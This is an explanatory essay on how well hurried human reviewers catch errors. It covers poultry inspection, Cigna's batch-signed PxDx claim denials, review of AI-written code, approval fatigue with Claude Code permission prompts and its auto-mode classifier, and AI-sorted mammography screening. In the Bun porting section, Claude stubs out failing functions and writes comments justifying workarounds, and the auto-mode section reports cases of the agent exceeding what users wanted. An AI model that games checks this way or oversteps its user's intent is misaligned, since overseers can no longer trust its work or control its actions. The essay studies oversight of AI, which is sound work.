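Several of the official grounds for slowing a line, such as a high rate of disease or sloppy gutting, are problems that affect many birds, so an inspector can notice them even at a speed that makes individual defects easy to miss. But repetition helps only if the inspector has a reasonable chance of noticing each case, and inspectors don't have that chance with contamination inside the cavity.

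The same calculation applies to a person who checks AI outputs. Suppose a program uses last year's tax rate in 20 of the 200 invoices it writes, and the reviewer has a 29 percent chance of noticing the mistake in each. The reviewer will almost certainly find at least one, and can then search the rest for the same mistake. If a single invoice has a wrong digit that is equally hard to spot, the reviewer will probably miss it. A reviewer who doesn't know that the tax rate has changed could approve all 20 faulty invoices, even with plenty of time for each.

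## Insurance doctors who signed automated denials in seconds

In two months of 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica published both figures in March 2023, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal company documents and interviews with former employees.

At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, denied 121,000 in January and February 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week. One colleague denied more than 80,000 in two months and another denied more than 63,000, so three people seem to have signed most of the total.

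### How PxDx worked

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor who bills an insurer sends one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna had listed the diagnoses that justified each procedure, and its software checked the codes on each claim against that list. Cigna paid matching claims automatically. The software put the others in batches of proposed denials, which a medical director signed electronically, a batch at a time.

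A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". That is 0.2 seconds per claim, less than an inspector has for each bird on the fastest chicken lines. Even the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long, because glancing at a list of 50 for a minute and then signing it would produce the same average.

PxDx was rule-based software, not a language model, and Cigna had adopted it more than a decade before the investigation. It gave the same answer whenever it received the same codes, so an expert could check each rule once instead of checking every result. But a bad rule would cause the same mistake in every claim it applied to. The software also had no information about the patient beyond the codes. A doctor could have learned more from the medical record, but former employees said the medical directors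 never saw it.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system and considered adding the test to the PxDx list. It estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

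In the chicken plants, fewer inspectors and faster lines left less time to inspect each bird. At Cigna, the reviews were short to begin with, which made it worthwhile to issue denials in large numbers.

### Cigna's reply

*The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payments to doctors. Cigna uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and Cigna pays automatically when a claim includes one of them. The company pays 94 percent of the claims that PxDx checks, and the denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims.

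Cigna says the review does not deny anyone care, because it takes place after the patient has had the treatment. A doctor whose claim is denied can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, discuss it with a medical director, or appeal. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for claims that PxDx has denied. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It compares PxDx to the system Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, uses. However, ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic checks reject wrongly coded claims and do not refuse payment on medical grounds.

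Much of Cigna's reply is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 percent, PxDx checked about five million claims in those two months and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. But the 94 percent measures the software's decisions, not how often a medical director looked at a proposed denial and decided to pay. Neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives that number.

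A refusal after a test can't prevent the test, as Cigna says, but it can leave the patient with a bill. The company's own presentation on the nerve test mentioned a "potential for increased out of pocket costs". A patient who has paid one such bill may hesitate before the next test.

Cigna calls the average of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but offers no other figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna says its medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", a list that does not include the patient's medical record.

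### What the signature had to mean

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues may deny a request as not medically necessary. State regulations also call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim.

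The provision on physicians specifies who must decide, but not how long the doctor should take or what to read. A denial letter signed by a medical director looks the same whether the director studied the file or clicked to approve a batch of denials, so a signature could formally satisfy the requirement. A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it.

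Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the company argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx to approve or deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would judge medical necessity, and Drozd found it unreasonable to read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. The appeals court in *AFGE v. Glickman* had reasoned similarly about federal inspectors who watched plant employees sort the birds.

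At this stage of a case, however, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the doctors took 1.2 seconds or that Cigna broke the law. In the same ruling, Judge Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna supplied evidence that the system had never handled their bills and they had no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits, since patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision.

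The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to members of employers' health plans and that it violated California's law on unfair competition. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and two remain. Later that month, the parties were still taking testimony. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by October 29 to let them represent other patients and that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut also concerns PxDx, and neither court appears to have decided whether the system was lawful.

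Cigna opposes a class action partly on the grounds that the reasons for denial differ "from claim to claim", because different services fall under different coverage policies. But such differences also make it harder to defend signing the denials in batches.

### Newer rules

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The Act covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and "other software tools", so it would apply to code matching even if PxDx is not an algorithm, as Cigna (2025) maintains in its answer to the lawsuit.

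The Act indirectly sets a minimum review time by specifying what the doctor has to consider, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. It sets no explicit minimum and no maximum caseload. To enforce the indirect minimum, a regulator needs to know how long reviews take. Insurers may already have much of the data. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards with the number of PxDx cases they had cleared, so a regulator who also knew their working hours could calculate the average time per claim.

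Other states have followed. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes legislatures moving from general AI laws to rules on coverage decisions. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Connecticut announced rules in September 2026 for insurers that run its state employees' health plans. Federal law generally overrides state rules on employers' benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. Judge Drozd held that California's older requirement that a physician make the decision falls within that exception, which may help the newer state laws survive similar challenges.

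A bill in Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, would require a licensed professional to personally decide any denial that involves medical judgement. According to Skeete's summary, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, reviewers could not presume that an AI system's output was valid, and insurers would have to disclose the system's role and the reviewer's credentials. The provisions in the summary don't include a minimum review time or a maximum caseload either.

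A minimum review time would require many more doctors. If each of the 300,000 denials had taken five minutes, the doctors would have worked 25,000 hours instead of 100, which is about 78 doctors working full time for two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient. Doctors could also get around a minimum by leaving a file open for five minutes before signing, so a regulator would still have to check the decisions.

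### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Patients can challenge a denial, but so few do that the share of successful appeals is a weak measure of how often the doctors were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80 percent of the Cigna denials that customers appealed were reversed. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, while the patients' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2 percent.

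The same appeal figures can result from very different numbers of wrong denials. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 50 and the insurer reverses 40. The number of wrong denials could have been only 40, if every patient with a good case appealed, or about 800, if the 50 who appealed were a typical sample.

In general, if *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *v* is the share of those appeals that succeed, then

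*a* × *v* ≤ share of all denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *v*),

provided that every appeal reaches the right answer. With 5 percent appealed and 80 percent reversed, the error rate could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent. With 0.2 percent appealed, the range is even wider.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have supplied information that was missing from the original claim. An insurer may also uphold a bad denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

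The same caution applies to a claim about UnitedHealth, another large insurer. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responds to social media posts about an AI system with a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs in the lawsuit based that figure on denials that patients had appealed, so it doesn't measure the error rate for all denials.

Independent doctors could audit a random sample of 400 of the 300,000 denials by reading the full medical records and deciding which claims Cigna should have paid. This would measure the error rate to within about five percentage points. At 15 minutes per record, the audit would take 100 hours, the same time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

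### How far it resembles a slaughter line

| | Fast chicken line | PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the items | The plant | Cigna's software |
| Who employs the reviewer | The federal government | Cigna |
| Who controls the pace | The plant, up to a legal maximum | Cigna, with no legal maximum |
| What the reviewer can see | The outside of every bird | Codes and basic claim details |
| Who gains when the reviewer approves | The plant | Cigna or its clients |
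| Who can challenge a missed error | Rarely anyone, since buyers can't see most of them | The patient or the treating doctor |

Cigna denies that it profits from refusals, but Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and helped the company's bottom line. Even if all the savings went to employers, an insurer that lowers their costs can more easily win their business. Cigna designed the batch process and tracked how many cases each doctor cleared, though ProPublica does not report that the company set a quota.

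A medical director who opened every file would have processed fewer cases and raised Cigna's costs. In this respect, the medical directors were more like the plant's own sorters than like federal inspectors.

Unlike a bird on a moving chain, a claim can wait until a doctor has time to read it. The pace at Cigna was a business decision, which makes PxDx a poor test of whether hurried reviewers miss more. The people in the microchip and X-ray experiments were trying to find defects. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that Cigna's medical directors were looking for wrongful denials, so more time alone might not have changed their decisions. In van Terheyden's case, a second Cigna doctor considered his records and still upheld the denial, which a reviewer from outside the company then reversed.

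## Software: reviewing AI-written code and approving agents' actions

Programmers who review code have more reason than Cigna's medical directors to look for mistakes, since they or their colleagues will have to work with the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine. A developer changes the code on a separate branch, so that unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and submits a pull request when the changes are ready. Other developers read the changes, ask for corrections if necessary, and merge them into the main version. From time to time the team packages the main version as a release.

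Like an insurance claim, a pull request can wait until a reviewer has time. But its author is waiting for the review, and a growing queue gives the team a reason to read faster or approve more changes unread.

### How fast people can read code

The usual advice on how fast to review code long predates AI coding tools. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing program, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The faster they read, the fewer defects they found per 1,000 lines. The article recommends reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and at most 400 lines at a time, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

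At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer has nine seconds per line. The Cisco developers must sometimes have exceeded the limits, because the average review covered 1,280 lines, though a few very large reviews may account for that average.

The company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study. According to a summary by Mike Conley, the researchers did not fully trust the defect records in the software's database, so they counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They also didn't know how many defects the reviewers had missed. Developers may read simple code quickly because it has few defects. Fast reviews would then find fewer defects even if speed did no harm.

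Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to rule out such explanations. They used two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, and controlled for other factors that could affect the result. Review speed still affected how many defects the reviews removed. But these programmers were checking their own work, which is a different task from reading a colleague's code or a model's.

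### A company that ordered twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month by using AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written, and the median one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

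The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. Automated reviewers handled much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent.

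The total number of pull requests had also grown. The table accounts for this growth by showing what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, so the number of pull requests with human comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Nearly all the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person, and the number that no person reviewed increased ninefold.

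A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found no faults. The data don't include how long reviewers spent reading, so they can't show how far the time per item fell. Towards the end of the period, the company began approving some software changes automatically after an AI review, without human review, an option that slaughterhouses don't have.

He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They drew about 9 percent more comments but no more rounds of correction. The researchers conclude that the delay came from a backlog of reviews rather than from code that needed more repairs. The measure is elapsed time, much of which may be waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily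 spend 20 percent longer reading.

The slowest pull requests also took longer to merge. Among merged pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from the first recorded change to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without a human comment.

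### Whether reverts count the missed faults

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests after the company's output doubled. That share would probably have risen if hurried reviewers had been letting many more faults through.

But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

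Other figures in the study are consistent with an increase in faults. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A smaller share of changes was reverted, but the total number of reverts rose. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have been repairing new AI-written code, or using AI to fix old faults they had never had time for. The researchers had no records linking fixes to the faults behind them. In a rough check of the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

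Even a perfect count of faults would not show how well the human reviewers were working, because the company had added automated reviewers. A good AI reviewer could keep the number of faults steady while people caught a smaller share of the faults that reached them, just as good sorting on a chicken line can hide poor inspection.

Faults are easier to trace in software than in poultry inspection because the change history records who altered each line and when. Researchers could link later bug fixes to the changes that caused the faults, then compare fault rates among changes that reviewers commented on, approved without comment or never saw. Teams probably send their riskiest changes to their most careful reviewers, so a fair test would have to assign some changes to each kind of review at random.

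### More code than releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone recorded 180 percent more commits, the small bundles of changes that make up a pull request. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases.

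The gap is even wider for lines of code. The same developers produced 17.3 times as many lines and 2.5 times as many pull requests, or about seven times as many lines per pull request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request almost doubled in length. A few huge pull requests could explain some of the difference, because they raise an average much more than a median.

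Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as review and launch. In their model, more code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage shows what that means. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human work, both equal to 1 before AI, and give them equal weight. Output is then

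*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code it would reach only 1.26. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has several such stages in a row.

On this account, people hold back the output, whereas on the slaughter line the extra birds went past the inspector anyway. But one release can contain any number of changes, so 30 percent more releases could mean much more than 30 percent more software. The human stages also include deciding what to build and preparing it for users, and the study can't isolate the delay due to review. It measures quality indirectly, mainly through ratings and downloads. It found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces it examined, but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months.

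### Porting half a million lines in 11 days

In one project, AI wrote code far faster than anyone could read it, and the resulting software worked. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Its developers were tired of a class of memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation. At peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. The change added 1,009,272 lines and took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models, so this is a company's account of its own product.

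A person reading the new code at the recommended 400 lines an hour would need 2,523 hours, or about 63 working weeks. To finish in 11 eight-hour days, that person would have to read 11,469 lines an hour, with 0.31 seconds for each line, slightly less than an inspector has for each bird at 175 a minute. Meeting that deadline at the recommended pace would take 29 full-time reviewers, and more if they compared every line with the original. A mechanical translation may be quicker to read than new code, but even at 1,000 lines an hour the job would take 12 people.

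Bun could do without those reviewers because it had an unusually large set of tests. A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either the old version or the new one, so the same tests worked on both. They made between 1.0 and 1.4 million comparisons on each of three operating systems. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and before merging the change, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running.

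The tests were the last step. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, then reported about 16,000 errors for Claude to fix.

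Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but spent most of the 11 days watching the process for recurring problems. At one point Claude was substituting empty functions for ones that wouldn't compile and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. This is process control, but Sumner could change the process at once, whereas an offline inspector who finds too many dirty birds has to get the plant to act.

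Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards. One came from an instruction that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. A Zig program always runs it, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive. The developers' debugging version still worked, and a human reviewer could easily have approved the line.

A careful reading might have caught another regression. Claude had set a memory limit to a value that a comment described as a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests evidently didn't include a project that large. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a proof checker can establish that a statement holds in every case.

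Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines of code, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But the 19 include only the regressions that people had found by July 2026. The count omits those still undiscovered, just as an inspector's count of diseased birds omits the ones the inspector missed.

Few projects start with a working program to copy and a million checks of what it should do. A new feature has neither, so someone has to decide what the code should do. If a model writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake about what was intended. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) recommends using tests and manual checks as evidence that code works, and keeping human review for risk, intent and accountability. GitHub's *The executive's guide* likewise treats tests as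 necessary but not sufficient, and advises keeping changes small enough for people to review.

### Agents that ask before they act

A reviewer receives a pull request when the work is finished. An agent that can delete files or send data may do damage before then, so some agents stop to ask for permission as they work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in March 2026 the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user by default before it wrote to a file or ran a command. A large task could produce a long series of requests.

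Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the actions Claude asked to take, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a rate of 97 percent, but reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude submitted before starting work.

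Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

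That is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of safety checking. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent no longer pauses for permission. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

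Some users still approve each action themselves when the work matters to others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on Kai's behalf, Kai goes back to approving each comment individually.

More broadly, however, people are less involved in agents' actions when tasks are complex. In Anthropic's data on agents that its customers had built, a person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one.

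### Two explanations for a high approval rate

An approval rate of 97 percent could mean that nearly all requests are harmless and users can see that they are. It could also mean that users have stopped reading. The rate itself hardly distinguishes the two. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the user's sensitivity, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user turns down for other reasons, such as wanting a different method. Then

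approval rate = 1 − *h* × *s* − (1 − *h*) × *f*.

Suppose that 1 percent of requests are harmful and users turn down 2 percent of the harmless ones. A careful user who catches 90 percent of the harmful requests approves 97.1 percent of all requests, while an inattentive user who catches 10 percent approves 97.9 percent. The inattentive user approves nine times as many harmful requests, but the two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point.

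Some evidence suggests that most requests are harmless. In a sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. The sample also includes actions that wouldn't have triggered a request for permission, and the share could be higher among those that would.

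The 39 percent rejection rate for plans shows that users read some of what an agent presents to them. But it doesn't establish whether they readily approve commands because they don't read them or because the commands carry out a plan they have already corrected.

An experiment that Anthropic reported in August gives stronger evidence that people don't read the requests they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

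The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. Still, 86 percent of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which should be among the easiest to recognise.

Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The cause may be fatigue or the rarity of dangerous commands, since people miss more of what they rarely see. But testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests, which would make them more common among those who reached 50. Choosing a random point in advance for each tester's dangerous command would help separate these explanations.

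These results suggest that both explanations are right. If most requests are harmless, a user who approves them without reading will rarely suffer for it and so has little reason to start reading again.

### What replaced the individual requests

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides on most of the approval requests that users used to see. Some routine actions, such as reading files, skip the check. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries to find a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions one by one.

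The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the other 11 percent would still have gone through. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who had been approving every action carefully.

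Adding a person to the classifier would have helped little in the experiment. Testers refused only six (5 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, so the ones it missed were also harder for people. Schoonard and colleagues had found a similar overlap among their microchip inspectors.

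Auto mode also changes what reaches the human reviewer. The classifier lets ordinary actions through and leaves the user with some of the doubtful ones, whereas pre-sorting on a chicken line leaves the inspector with mostly good birds. A user who sees three requests a day, one of them serious, may pay more attention than one who sees 200. Anthropic could now measure whether people do read these rarer requests more carefully.

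### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Three measurements would show whether users read the requests they approve.

| Measurement | If users read the requests | If users have stopped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a planted dangerous request during ordinary work | Most users refuse it | Most users approve it |
| Time between the request and the approval | Longer for long or unusual commands | Short, whatever the command |
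| Refusals in a random sample that experts have graded for harm | Much more common for harmful requests | About equally common for harmful and harmless requests |

The planted request is the most direct test, and the August experiment shows how to do it without running anything dangerous. Repeating the experiment in people's own projects, with their consent, would answer the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. Users who knew about the tests might check requests more carefully, but a company could treat that as a benefit and keep testing.

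Timing data would be easier to collect, since the program can record when it displays a request and when the user answers. Approvals that come too fast for anyone to have read the command would be good evidence of inattention. Slow approvals would be weaker evidence of attention, because the user may have been away from the desk.

Of the three, only the graded sample also measures how many requests are harmful, but it would have to be large. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, experts would need to grade 10,000 to find about 100, and users with a sensitivity of 13.6 percent would have refused only about 14 of those.

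## Breast-cancer screening: AI sorting before human reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and screening programmes are short of staff.

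A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested whether software could select which scans need a second reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* calls it the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening.

### How the trial sorted the scans

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. The imaging system randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The women and the staff who took the images did not know who was in which group. The radiologists knew, but each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

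In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists had instructions to read the scan without the marks first. In both groups, radiologists could take a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

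The table shows where radiologists found cancers among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. It leaves out 306 women whose scans the program failed to score.

| Risk score | Readers per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7 percent of scans with the top score contained 85 percent of the cancers found. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, finding one cancer among the lowest-risk scans takes about 100 hours.

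The six cancers in the top row are only the ones a single reader found, so they don't prove that few women in that group had cancer. In earlier studies that applied the same version of the program to old scans, 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds were in women whose scans had scored 10. More than half were therefore in women whose scans would have had one reader in MASAI.

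### Fewer readings, more cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
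| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group and found 29 percent more cancers, with only seven more false positives. Readings per woman, including those at consensus meetings, fell from 2.07 to 1.15.

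Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have harmed the woman. The largest increase was in invasive cancers, 270 compared with 217, and most of the additional ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists also found 68 cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 45. Three of these in each group were low-grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous. Among invasive cancers, however, those of the lowest grade increased the most, with 100 compared with 67.

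### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years if the woman has no further screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed, and others grew after it. According to Lång and colleagues, studies that re-examined the earlier mammograms found highly suspicious signs in about 20 to 30 percent of cases. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of fast-growing cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would indicate that one method missed more.

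The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the standard because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, though only just. The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, and the data are still compatible with an increase of up to 18 percent.

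The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. In the trial,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening therefore detected 338 of about 420 cancers (80.5 percent) in the AI group and 262 of about 355 (73.8 percent) in the control group. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

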